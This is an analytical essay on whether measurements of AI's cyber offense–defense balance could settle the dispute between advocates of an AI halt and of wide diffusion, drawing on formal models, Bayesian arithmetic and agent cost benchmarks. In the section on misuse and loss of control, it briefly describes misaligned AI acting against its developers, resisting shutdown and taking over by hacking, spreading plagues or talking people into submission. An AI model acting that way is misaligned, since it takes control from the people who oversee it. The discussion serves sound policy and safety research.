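# Measures that could settle the offense–defense dispute between advocates of an AI halt and advocates of wide diffusion

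## The dispute and what a deciding measure would have to do

The offense–defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent an attack or limit the damage. Scholars of war developed the idea for armies and fortifications, and it has returned in debates about artificial intelligence because a single AI capability often helps both attackers and defenders. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) gives an example. Current AI systems have become very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so criminals and spies will use them to break in, while the people who maintain the software will use them to find and repair the same weaknesses. Mozilla used Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and an attacker with the same model could have searched for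 the same ones.

People who want to halt the development of the most capable AI tend to say that attackers gain more than defenders when such a capability spreads, while people who want wide access tend to say that defenders gain more, or that they can. Much of the dispute is about how developers release their models. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters (the "weights"), run it on their own machines and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies. A restricted model stays on the developer's computers and customers use it over the internet, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut people off.

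Most of the measurable cases come from computer security, which uses a few terms that need defining. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is the maker's correction, and it protects a machine only after someone installs it there. A flaw that attackers use before the maker has a patch is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. A flaw that becomes public normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a shared catalog. The catalog lists only flaws that somebody found and reported, so a jump in the number of CVE entries may mean worse software or more diligent searching.

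### The case for a halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose terms for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model) and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would also stop research toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. People could keep using today's AI during the halt, which might last decades.

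The advocates of a halt raise the offense–defense balance when they answer the objection that society could build defenses and adapt, as it has with most dangerous technologies. They expect AI to produce some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, that are cheap to use for attack and "infeasibly difficult to defend against". Even where defense wins in the long run, they expect a period when AI systems can attack critical computer systems before defenders have hardened them all. They add that superintelligence may open new classes of technology, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They conclude that at least one catastrophic technology will almost certainly be too hard to defend against.

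The words "at least one" matter because the argument makes no claim about the average across domains. Favorable results in computer security would narrow the feared window, but they would not reduce the concern about biology or technologies nobody has invented. The passage also relies on examples rather than measurements, which is too little evidence to call the outcome "overwhelmingly likely".

Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting for better data, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability. Once such a model exists, they argue, governments must police its use as well as its training, which is far more invasive. They add that delay weakens the controls, citing a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would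 take 10^22, the bottom of the monitored range, in a little over four years.

### The case for wide diffusion

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues from a worry about power. The name is his shorthand for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technology selectively, favoring tools that protect better than they destroy and that do not give more power to a central authority. His examples include air filtering, open-source vaccines and more secure computer hardware. He ties defense to freedom because he thinks decentralized societies thrive where defense is easy, and he expects general conflict and then rule by the strongest where it is hard.

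So Buterin's argument requires that people can shift the balance, but not that it already favors defenders. He criticizes other supporters of decentralization who ignore the balance, because they have no answer to the constant risk of catastrophe in a world that favors offense. He also distrusts the alternatives, arguing that central authorities are often the source of the danger and that a slowdown rewards whoever cheats most plausibly.

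He is not purely an opponent of halting, though. In response to critics who think superintelligence may be only a few years off, he backs legal liability, and if that proves too weak, he would build the capacity for a "soft pause" that cuts the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. One version would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that stops working unless three international bodies sign off every week. He regards all this as a stopgap, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will likely run on a laptop five years later. Bankless reports that in May 2026 he added a more hopeful argument, that AI can help programmers with formal verification, which uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended, and so remove flaws before anyone exploits them.

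Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the more direct case for diffusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They note that defenders can methodically probe their own systems and fix flaws before attackers find them. Google, for instance, added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program malformed input to see what breaks, and found security problems in open-source software more effectively than before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if developers make their models useless for finding bugs, defenders will lose the tool while motivated attackers train their own. They add that one leaked model can undo a restriction. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb attacks and recover from them.

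They write that restricting these capabilities in computer security would be counterproductive unless the balance changes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by the same two authors, explains why that condition matters. They expect AI to transform the labor market slowly because organizations adopt new tools slowly, but an attacker can use those tools to do harm immediately. They therefore rely on historical evidence to support their optimism about misuse. Automated bug-finding tools have outperformed unaided humans for years and have been free to download, and defenders have used them more effectively than attackers have.

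The precedent is real but imperfect, because a fuzzer only finds a place where a program crashes, and a skilled person then has to turn the crash into a working attack. The newer AI systems that Schneier on Security describes do some of that work too. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that, for a while during the earlier transition, internet worms upset the balance completely and teenagers could knock major websites offline. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

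### Nonproliferation, with a head start for defenders

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept the halt advocates' premise about misuse but reject a halt. They argue that AI often favors the attacker in biology and in critical infrastructure. Cures take longer to develop than new pathogens. Known flaws in the old software that runs power and water systems stay unpatched for years, because operators cannot take the systems offline or the software's maker has gone out of business. They make an exception for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser.

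From this they conclude that dual-use technology should be spread widely where defense dominates, and withheld where offense dominates and the possible harm is catastrophic. Someone who accepts this rule could welcome an open-weight model that finds browser bugs and oppose one with an expert's command of virology. They propose an international prohibition on releasing the weights of the latter. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium, arguing that militaries want precisely the hazardous capabilities and that no state could verify another's restraint. Scher and colleagues answer the point about verification with their scheme of chip inspections, so the two groups' remaining disagreement is largely about what governments would agree to and enforce.

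Nonproliferation also leaves room for a compromise that recurs in this debate, which is to give defenders a restricted model before attackers can get an equivalent. Mozilla's work on Firefox shows what defenders might do with such a model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evaluations before release could help defenders by giving them more time, though they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Scher and colleagues have considered plans to empower defenders early and find them inadequate. The value of the compromise depends on the length of the head start and the speed of repair, both of which can in principle be measured.

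### Misuse and loss of control

The arguments so far mostly concern misuse, in which a person uses AI as a tool to do harm. In a loss of control, the AI system itself acts against the intentions of its developers and users, and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Specialists call the underlying fault misalignment. Scher and colleagues base their proposal chiefly on the danger of losing control. They think humanity could probably survive catastrophes caused by misuse, but that extinction becomes plausible when AI systems stop being passive tools.

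Misuse and loss of control can overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three routes to loss of control: society may come to depend on automated decisions until it cannot withdraw, automated AI research may advance faster than its safeguards, or one person may deliberately release a capable system without safeguards. In the third case, misuse causes the loss of control.

The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters for measurement. A falling rate of successful cyberattacks by criminals is not evidence that developers can give a superintelligent system the right goals, so a halt advocate worried about misalignment could concede every point about misuse and still support a halt. But some people who support a halt, or who might, do not worry about misalignment, and Scher and colleagues explicitly appeal to them by pointing out that a halt would also reduce misuse. The offense–defense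 balance could settle the question for those people.

Diffusion advocates see a closer connection. Buterin says an AI taking over the world would hack computers, create a plague, or talk people into submission. Each method has a matching defense that is useful whether the attacker is a person or a machine. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect hardened infrastructure to protect against misaligned systems. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth until further measurement resolved the uncertainty.

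If they are right about the connection, evidence that defense is gaining would count against both dangers. Scher and colleagues could reply that an adversary much more intelligent than its defenders might attack in ways for which nobody has a baseline. The dispute is therefore partly about how far results about human attackers apply to AI attackers, and the data now available bear directly only on misuse.

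### Five tests for a deciding measure

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will ever reconcile the two worldviews, whose differences they call "unlikely to be empirically resolved". In the same essay they ask researchers to measure the offense–defense balance in each domain. The two positions are consistent because a worldview combines many assumptions, while evidence can bear on a much narrower claim, such as that hospitals will lose more than their attackers gain if a certain capability becomes open-weight. Only some kinds of evidence would be suitable, and it is worth setting the requirements before looking at results.

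**Both sides must agree beforehand whether a rise in the measure is good or bad news.** Mozilla's count of 271 vulnerabilities doesn't meet this requirement. A diffusion advocate sees holes that Mozilla can close, while a halt advocate sees proof that a machine can find that many in one of the most heavily examined programs in the world, and wonders about programs without a maintainer like Mozilla. Both sides will keep citing counts of discovered flaws in their favor until they agree on a companion figure, such as the share that defenders fixed before anyone exploited them.

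**The two sides expect different readings.** This is the requirement that people most often overlook, and some arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that offense dominates, and the following year brings little harm from AI-enabled attacks. How far should that person's confidence fall? Write O for "offense dominates", D for the rival view that it does not, and L for a low-harm year. Bayes' rule gives:

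P(O | L) = P(L | O) × P(O) / [P(L | O) × P(O) + P(L | D) × P(D)]

Suppose a low-harm year has a probability of 0.1 if offense dominates and 0.8 if it does not. Someone who was 90 percent confident that offense dominates should, after one such year, lower their confidence to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.08), or about 53 percent. But if a low-harm year has a probability of 0.7 even when offense dominates, their confidence should barely fall, to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.08), or about 89 percent.

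The same holds for a diffusion advocate who gives only a 10 percent chance to offense dominating. If the year turns out badly, that person should move to about 33 percent with the first pair of probabilities and about 14 percent with the second.

The figures are invented, but the weak case is realistic. A halt advocate can give good reasons to expect a quiet year: the worst capabilities are still in restricted models, catastrophes are rare in any single year, and the systems that cause most concern do not exist yet. Each reason raises the probability the advocate gives a quiet year from 0.1 toward 0.7. Waiting longer would not help much. At 0.7 against 0.8, it takes about sixteen quiet years to shift someone's view as far as one quiet year does at 0.1 against 0.8, and even that assumes the years are independent, which they are not if the same explanation covers all of them. A more specific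 claim would help. "Offense will dominate at some future level of capability" is consistent with almost any observation, but a forecast that names a capability, a class of targets and a date can turn out wrong, provided the forecaster writes down the probabilities before the year begins.

**An independent body can repeat the measurement.** Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the company Epic, that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions relied partly on physicians having already recognized the condition. AI developers who test their own models, and security firms that count the attacks their own products blocked, can make the same kind of error without any dishonesty, and they also have a commercial interest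 in the results. Outsiders can rerun a test on an open-weight model at any time, but to rerun one on a restricted model they need permission from the developer, who may have changed the model since the first test. Public records of harm have a different weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it records what journalists found newsworthy.

**A deciding measure would have to give its result before an irreversible release.** If the result comes later, both camps will have to act on what they already believed. For Hendrycks and colleagues, the deadline is when a developer publishes the weights, because they can't be recalled. Scher and colleagues set it earlier, before anyone trains the dangerous system. If publicly available models trail the best ones by only a few months, annual loss statistics will usually describe a capability that has already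 spread. The other side also sees harm in waiting. Buterin considers every delay to beneficial technology harmful, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear that emergency restrictions would permanently expand government power.

A deciding measure should be hard for anyone with a stake in the result to manipulate. A developer who wants to publish a model has reason to choose a flattering test, a security vendor has reason to choose a frightening one, and campaigners on either side can pick the results that suit them. A company can raise its patch rate by never registering the flaws it does not intend to fix, and a researcher can inflate a count of discoveries with trivial ones. Even honest scores can fail to reflect what they are supposed to measure. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but this told people little about whether it could practice law, because the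 exam rewards the recall that language models are best at. A test of simulated break-ins can mislead in the same way if its targets lack the monitoring and human staff that a real intruder would face.

These requirements conflict. Everyone cares about actual harm, and most people agree which direction is good, but it appears late and, as the arithmetic shows, may distinguish poorly between the two views. Controlled experiments can produce a result before a release, and other laboratories can repeat them, but their usefulness depends on how closely the test resembles a real attack on a defended target. The simplest thing such an experiment can measure is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack.

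## What an attack costs compared with its defense

Political scientists first defined the comparison of costs precisely when writing about land war. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offense–defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If a defender's army costs $1 billion and an attacker would need a $3 billion army to beat it, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio favors the defender. They assumed that both sides plan sensibly, because otherwise the ratio would reflect the generals' skill as well as the technology.

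In principle, the same cost ratio works for software. It divides the attacker's cost of success by the defender's cost of preventing it, so a high value again favors defenders. Most of the problems with the measure arise because people who study computer security, unlike those who study armies, don't have even a rough idea of what to count on each side.

In 2017, Rebecca Slayton argued that cyberspace as a whole has no offense–defense balance. In her view, a balance exists only between a particular attacker and a particular defender, and it depends heavily on how well each organization is run, because a competent team may cheaply secure a system that a disorganized one cannot. Her main case was Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. She estimated that the attack probably cost more than the defense, contrary to what most people assume about cyberattacks.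 She also judged that both sides valued the outcome at far more than they spent. An attacker may therefore spend more than the defender when the prize is large enough, so the cost ratio alone cannot predict how many attacks will happen.

### Why the balance can reverse as both sides spend more

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how the offense–defense balance changes when both sides spend more. The question matters for AI because cheap machine labor acts like a large increase in everybody's budget. In simple models of ground invasions and software attacks, they found that extra investment helps the attacker while spending is low and the defender once it is high, a pattern they called offensive-then-defensive scaling.

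In the software case, the attacker needs a flaw that the defender has not found and repaired. When both sides spend very little, neither finds much, so the attacker usually has nothing to use. When both spend more, the attacker begins to find flaws, and most of these are still open because the program has many flaws and the two searches rarely overlap. As spending rises further, the searches overlap more, and the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker finds. Eventually the defender has found nearly every flaw, and extra effort gives the attacker almost nothing more to use.

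A toy calculation with invented numbers shows the turn. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability p, the searches are independent, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can use a particular flaw with probability p × (1 − p), which is the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender does not. The chance of having at least one usable flaw is:

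1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]^10

When both sides spend the same amount, the attacker's chance of having a way in still depends on p. It is about 9 percent when p is 1 percent, 94 percent when p is 50 percent, and about 9 percent again when p is 99 percent.

The result partly supports each camp. The middle of the curve is the dangerous transition that halt advocates expect, but diffusion advocates can answer that holding back AI tools keeps defenders there. The far end of the curve may not exist, because it depends on conditions that the toy calculation assumes.

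The first condition is that defenders keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the favorable half of the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense. Leading technology companies do, and some already fund speculative AI defenses. But if an attacker finds 95 percent of the flaws and a neglected organization finds 5 percent, the formula (with a separate probability for each side) gives the attacker a nearly 100 percent chance of finding a way in. The second condition is that fixes are installed. If 40 percent of machines never receive them, an attacker who searches well can enter those machines almost every time, however thorough the defender's search was. The third condition is that the supply of flaws runs out, which may not happen if programmers or their AI assistants add new ones as fast as others remove them.

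The pattern also doesn't hold for every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation across military cases, and that some technologies, such as missiles, probably favor offense as investment grows. The paper suggests that some AI capabilities could behave the same way. For example, it says a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker model.

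### Three formal models from 2026

Garfinkel and Dafoe described the shape of a curve, and several papers from 2026 try to explain what determines a defender's position on it. Each paper defines a quantity that researchers could in principle estimate.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models the AI arms race between one attacker and one defender. In his notation, q is the probability of a breach through one attack surface, meaning one way into an organization, such as its email. The letter a stands for how intensively the attacker deploys AI, and d for how intensively the defender does. He defines the arms race ratio as:

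R = (∂q/∂a) / (−∂q/∂d)

R is the rise in breach probability when the attacker deploys slightly more AI, divided by the fall when the defender deploys slightly more. If R is below 1, an extra unit of defensive AI removes more risk than an extra unit of offensive AI adds, and above 1 it removes less.

Because a and d are dimensionless intensities, not dollars, comparing a dollar of attack with a dollar of defense requires multiplying R by the price of a unit of defense and dividing by the price of a unit of attack. If R is 0.5 but a unit of defense costs four times as much as a unit of attack, a dollar of attack has twice the effect of a dollar of defense, even though R alone favors the defender.

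R is also awkward to track because it can rise even as the defender becomes safer. In Bono's model, the attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and erodes the defender's AI. A defender who deploys more AI gives the attacker more to erode, so R rises with d. In an example with made-up values, the breach probability starts at 20 percent and R at 0.5, with no AI on either side. The defender then deploys one unit while the attacker's AI is just beginning to appear, and a small amount of attacker AI erodes defenses at a rate of 50 percent per unit. The breach probability falls to about 8 percent, but R quadruples to 2, in the attacker's favor. Someone who read R without q would draw the wrong conclusion.

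Bono's central result concerns organizations with many attack surfaces. Suppose a security team must divide a fixed capacity for examining alarms among ten surfaces. If what it learns on one surface doesn't apply to the others, R starts at 5, ten times its value of 0.5 for a single surface. If the lessons carry over fully, R stays at 0.5, and if only a tenth as much carries over, R starts at about 2.6. He argues from this that companies tend to spend too much on private defense, which partly just diverts attackers to someone else, and too little on sharing information about attacks. However, he derives R from assumed functions and estimates none of its six components from attack data.

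Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask how much defense would make an attacker give up. A Stackelberg game is one in which the first player commits to a choice and the second sees it before responding. Here the defender of an AI system first pays for two capabilities, discovering vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them and repairing the system after a compromise. The attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker's best choice is not to search at all when:

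m × μ ≥ (v × r) / c_A

On the left, m is the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and μ is the rate at which it repairs a compromised system. On the right, v is the attacker's gain per unit of time inside, r is how productive the attacker's searching is, and c_A is the cost of a unit of searching. In the baseline example, the left side is 1, the right side is 4, and the attacker gets in half of the time. Doubling both the discovery rate and the repair rate would deter the attack. If AI then halved the attacker's costs, the right side would rise from 4 to 8 and the defender would again fall short of it.

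The inequality suggests that if AI doubles the speed at which attacker and defender each find flaws, the comparison is unchanged, because both r and m double. The defender gains ground only if repair also speeds up, while the attacker gains ground if searching also costs less. Repair speed is therefore the quantity to measure, and a test of only how well models find flaws would miss it.

The model also distinguishes what would deter an attacker from what a defender would sensibly pay for. If repair speed is fixed, deterrence is worth buying only if discovery costs less than a certain amount, which rises with the defender's loss relative to the attacker's gain. A hospital that loses far more from an outage than a criminal gang collects in ransom therefore has good reason to spend heavily, although the model does not account for whether the hospital can afford it. Majumdar and Chavan call their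 parameters illustrative and say they did not calibrate them to attack data, so the numbers above show how the mechanism works but are not estimates of the balance between offense and defense.

Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, come closer to running a measurement. They study honeypots, which are decoy computers where intruders waste effort while the defender watches. Their Deception Exchange Rate divides attackers' effort inside the decoy by the defender's total burden of running it, including computing, energy, staff time and risk. As with the cost ratio, a higher value is better for the defender.

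Cantelli-Forti and colleagues built a decoy system from Cowrie, an existing honeypot program, and a language model that improvises answers to unusual commands. They could easily log the defender's token use (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which developers price their models). They cut it from about 13,100 tokens a session to about 4,900 by letting ordinary software handle routine commands and by trimming what they sent to the model. The attacker's spending is much harder to measure because a defender cannot see an intruder's bills. They propose to infer the attacker's effort from time spent, commands typed, repeat visits and the complexity of uploaded files, but they have not yet run a controlled test of this method.

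They do work through one example, which gives a value of about 0.5. They scaled each quantity against the largest value in their own sessions, so 1 is not a break-even point and 0.5 does not mean that the attacker spent half as much as the defender. They say explicitly that the figure is not a claim of asymmetric cost, and they recommend the metric only for ranking decoy designs under the same assumptions. The example still shows a difficulty with every version of the cost ratio: each side knows its own costs but has to guess the other's. Researchers can avoid this by playing both sides themselves.

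### What attacking and defending agents cost to run

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published cost figures for attacks. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks with planted weaknesses, in which an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use tools over many steps) tries to carry out a complete attack. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

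AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of a range run that uses 100 million tokens. A run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's restricted models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. AISI also compared costs on shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

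The figures for the shorter tasks are better evidence about cost, because both models succeeded at the same tasks. The range figures give only the price of an attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older restricted model, so the $1.19 paid for a failed attempt. The cost of a success is the price per run divided by the chance of succeeding. If a model finished one run in ten at $85 per run, each completed attack would cost $850 on average, while a model that never finishes would not complete an attack however much was spent.

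AISI adds that it used advertised prices and ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ. The ranges also have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore measured the cost of attacking an unguarded network, which probably represents some small organizations well but a bank poorly. Because the tests include no spending on defense, they can't provide a ratio of attack cost to defense cost.

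*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) limits what attacking and defending agents can spend, to compare them fairly. The offensive test is Cybench, a set of 39 puzzles in which an agent has to break into or decode something to recover a hidden string. The defensive test is 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a public training exercise in which the agent searches a fictional company's logs to work out how intruders defaced its website and infected its systems with ransomware. Most runs had a cap of $2.10 per question.

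On offense, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 percent of the puzzles at a reported $1.16 per solved puzzle. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86.4 percent at $1.45. On defense, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 percent of the available points at $2.98 per thousand points. The offensive and defensive costs can't be compared directly, because a solved puzzle and a thousand exercise points are different units. The defensive task also begins after the intruder has succeeded, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model can prevent an attack.

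Additional spending improved both models' scores more on offense than on defense. Kassianik and colleagues replayed the finished runs as if each question had a limit of $0.80 and compared the scores. Spending above that limit raised Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 percentage points on offense and 2.6 points on defense. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 10.3 points on offense and nothing on defense. DeepSeek's lower prices did not help its model on defense either. In a separate run, doubling the defensive limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. An attacking agent that has failed can try something else, while a defending agent that has missed the crucial log entry tends to keep searching in the wrong place.

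That is some evidence for the attackers' side of the argument, but several things weaken it. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, gaining 2.6 points on offense and 6.9 on defense. Opus 4.8 had already scored above 90 percent on the defensive test before it spent the extra money, so it had little room to improve. The exercise is also old and public. Without access to the logs, Opus 4.8 still earned half the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9 percent, which suggests that some of the answers were in their training data. The costs also leave out infrastructure and analysts' time, which are a large part of what a real security team pays for.

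The reported cost per solved puzzle may be about three times too high. Kassianik and colleagues ran each puzzle three times. The Opus 4.8 run cost $94.58, although 39 puzzles at $2.10 each could cost no more than $81.90. The total therefore seems to cover all three attempts, while the number of solved puzzles is an average for one. If so, correcting the figures would not change the ranking of the models, but a cost ratio that used the reported figures would be wrong by a factor of three.

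Refusals can distort the price further. GPT-5.6 Sol, a restricted OpenAI model, solved only 9.4 percent of the puzzles because it declined 106 of 117 attempts. It still had the lowest cost per solution of any model, $0.42, because a refusal costs almost nothing. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the same model solved 87.2 percent, though Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the two runs. DeepSeek v4 Flash refused nothing. For someone who cannot pass verification, the price of a restricted model's tokens is therefore a poor guide to the cost of an attack, and the cheapest capable open-weight model may be a better one. Diffusion advocates would add that refusals also hinder defenders, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused every offensive puzzle but also declined 5 of 93 attempts at the purely defensive exercise.

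A fairer comparison would have attackers and defenders work on the same flaw, because exploiting a flaw and patching it are much closer to being opposites than solving a puzzle and reading a log. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) provides a design for this. As Kassianik and colleagues describe it, the benchmark has agents detect, exploit and patch vulnerabilities in real software, and it attaches dollar values from bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

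The dollar values in such a benchmark are bounties, the amounts companies were willing to pay to learn about flaws, so they don't measure the cost ratio. If an agent spends $10 on tokens to patch a flaw that carried a $5,000 bounty, $10 is the cost and $5,000 is an estimate of the benefit. The bounty is also a poor guide to what the flaw is worth to a criminal, who may be able to use it against thousands of companies that paid no bounty. Bounties are good for weighting results so that a serious flaw counts for more than a trivial one. To get a cost ratio, a researcher would still need to record what the agents spent on exploiting and on patching, and then add the cost of the human work that follows a patch.

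### One exploit and three possible denominators

How the cost of an attack compares with the cost of defense depends on what counts as the defense. Suppose one working browser exploit costs an attacker $1,000, a round figure suggested by an AI experiment on Firefox. The defender's costs here are assumptions chosen for illustration. Writing a fix costs $500, or about half a day of an engineer's time. Updating every user costs $10 million, or five cents' worth of bandwidth and inconvenience for each of 200 million people. A year of the browser maker's security program costs $20 million.

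| What counts as the defense | Assumed cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one fix | $500 | 2 |
| Updating every user | $10 million | 0.0001 |
| A year's security program | $20 million | 0.00005 |

In the first line, the defender pays half what the attacker does, while the last line makes defense look hopeless. The two lines differ by a factor of 40,000, even though the attack is the same and none of the three costs is absurd.

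Some of the difference comes from carelessly charging the whole cost of a security program or an update to a single exploit or fix. If a program stops 400 exploits a year, each costs $50,000 to stop, and the ratio rises to 0.02. If a typical update contains 50 fixes, each costs $200,000 to deliver, and the ratio is 0.005. These corrections narrow the range from a factor of 40,000 to a factor of 400, which is still far too wide to settle an argument.

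The attacker's $1,000 is no more reliable. It covers only the browser exploit, and the attacker also has to get victims to load it, take something of value and avoid arrest. But an attacker who uses the exploit against 1,000 people spends only $1 per person. The defender may also have to fix every flaw that an attacker might find, not just the one the attacker chose. If there are 100 such flaws and each costs $500 to fix, the defender spends $50,000 while the attacker spends $1,000, even under the most favorable of the three ways of counting.

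Each way of counting is useful for a different decision. An engineer with a bug report wants to know what one more fix costs. A company setting next year's budget wants the cost of the whole program. A government deciding whether society can withstand the release of a powerful open-weight model needs the cost of protecting everyone, including people who never update their software. The third cost is closest to what halt and diffusion advocates disagree about, but it has the least measured data, because laboratory tests stop when an agent has written a patch or submitted an answer.

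### Whether one number can describe cyber conflict

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments from the literature that offense has the advantage and nine that defense does, and asked how AI might change each. He did the same for 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, and ended with 44 ways in which AI might affect it, some of which help attackers and some defenders. He concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about which side AI favors.

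Several of his arguments pull in opposite directions. Attackers need only one success, but they may have to get through every layer of a defense to achieve it. They choose when to strike, but an attack takes time, and defenders can watch their own networks while it unfolds. Defenders design the systems under attack, but they also have to keep them running, so they can't experiment as freely as attackers can. AI that works fast but unreliably would therefore suit attackers better, and a large gain in reliability might matter more to defenders. Comparing attack and defense by price per token leaves out all of these factors.

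Lohn also points out that people use "offense–defense balance" to mean relative spending, the amount of damage, the power to coerce another country, or how much inconvenience people accept for security. These measures can move in different directions. A country could spend more on defense every year and suffer less damage each time, yet someone looking only at the budget would say that offense was winning. Even the question of expense is unsettled. Lohn says his earlier work with colleagues found cost estimates for offensive operations that differed by a factor of a million.

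A single figure is also doubtful, according to CSET's summary of the research, because attackers and defenders have many goals and many ways of reaching them. A spy wants to stay hidden for years, while a ransomware gang wants the victim to notice at once. If browser exploits become expensive, the gang can turn to stolen passwords. The cost ratio for browsers would improve for defenders, but the gang's income would stay the same.

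Because of these objections, no one can claim to have found *the* cost ratio for cyberspace. The objections matter much less if researchers take one task, define exactly what counts as success for each side, and repeat the measurement as models improve. Lohn himself says that the strategically useful question is whether AI shifts the balance, and changes in a ratio can reveal a shift even if its level is arbitrary. For example, if researchers always leave out the attacker's cost of laundering money, and that cost stays the same share of the total, the omission doesn't affect comparisons between years.

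But the choice of task can change the direction of the trend as well as its level. If better AI cuts the cost of the $1,000 exploit to $250 and the cost of writing the $500 fix to $50, the ratio of attack cost to defense cost rises from 2 to 5, and the defender is gaining. If the defense cost is instead the $200,000 needed to deliver the fix to users, and AI doesn't reduce it, the ratio falls from 0.005 to 0.00125, and the attacker is gaining. A diffusion advocate could publish the first series and a halt advocate the second, both with correct arithmetic.

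Agreeing on the task in advance would prevent that. The task should cover the whole job, from finding the flaw to protecting an agreed share of the machines that have it. Researchers should also pick more than one kind of target, because a rising ratio for an automatically updated browser would be weak evidence to a halt advocate about a water utility's old control software. Parts of the laboratory half of such a test already exist and cost a few dollars per attempt. Finding out what it costs to install a repair on the utility's machines is more expensive and requires asking the utility.

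## How long a dangerous capability stays restricted

Defenders need time as well as money to install repairs, and they have more time when the most capable AI models stay restricted for longer. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the interval before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a response to Hendrycks and colleagues. She agrees with them that people will attempt attacks with AI and that society is not ready to stop those attacks. But she thinks an indefinite effort to keep dangerous models from spreading would fail and would take away a good deal of people's freedom.

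Toner's reason is that any given level of performance gets cheaper to match over time, a trend Scher and colleagues also cite. Someone who wants to break into a power grid needs only a model good enough for that job. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in a large plot of ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch everyone with that much land. She concludes that governments can delay the spread of a dangerous capability for a while, and should use that time to prepare.

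The buffer begins when experts can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any company has built the model in question. That gives two ways to lengthen it: delay the open release, or forecast the capability earlier. Defenders are ready in time only if:

hardening time < advance warning + head start

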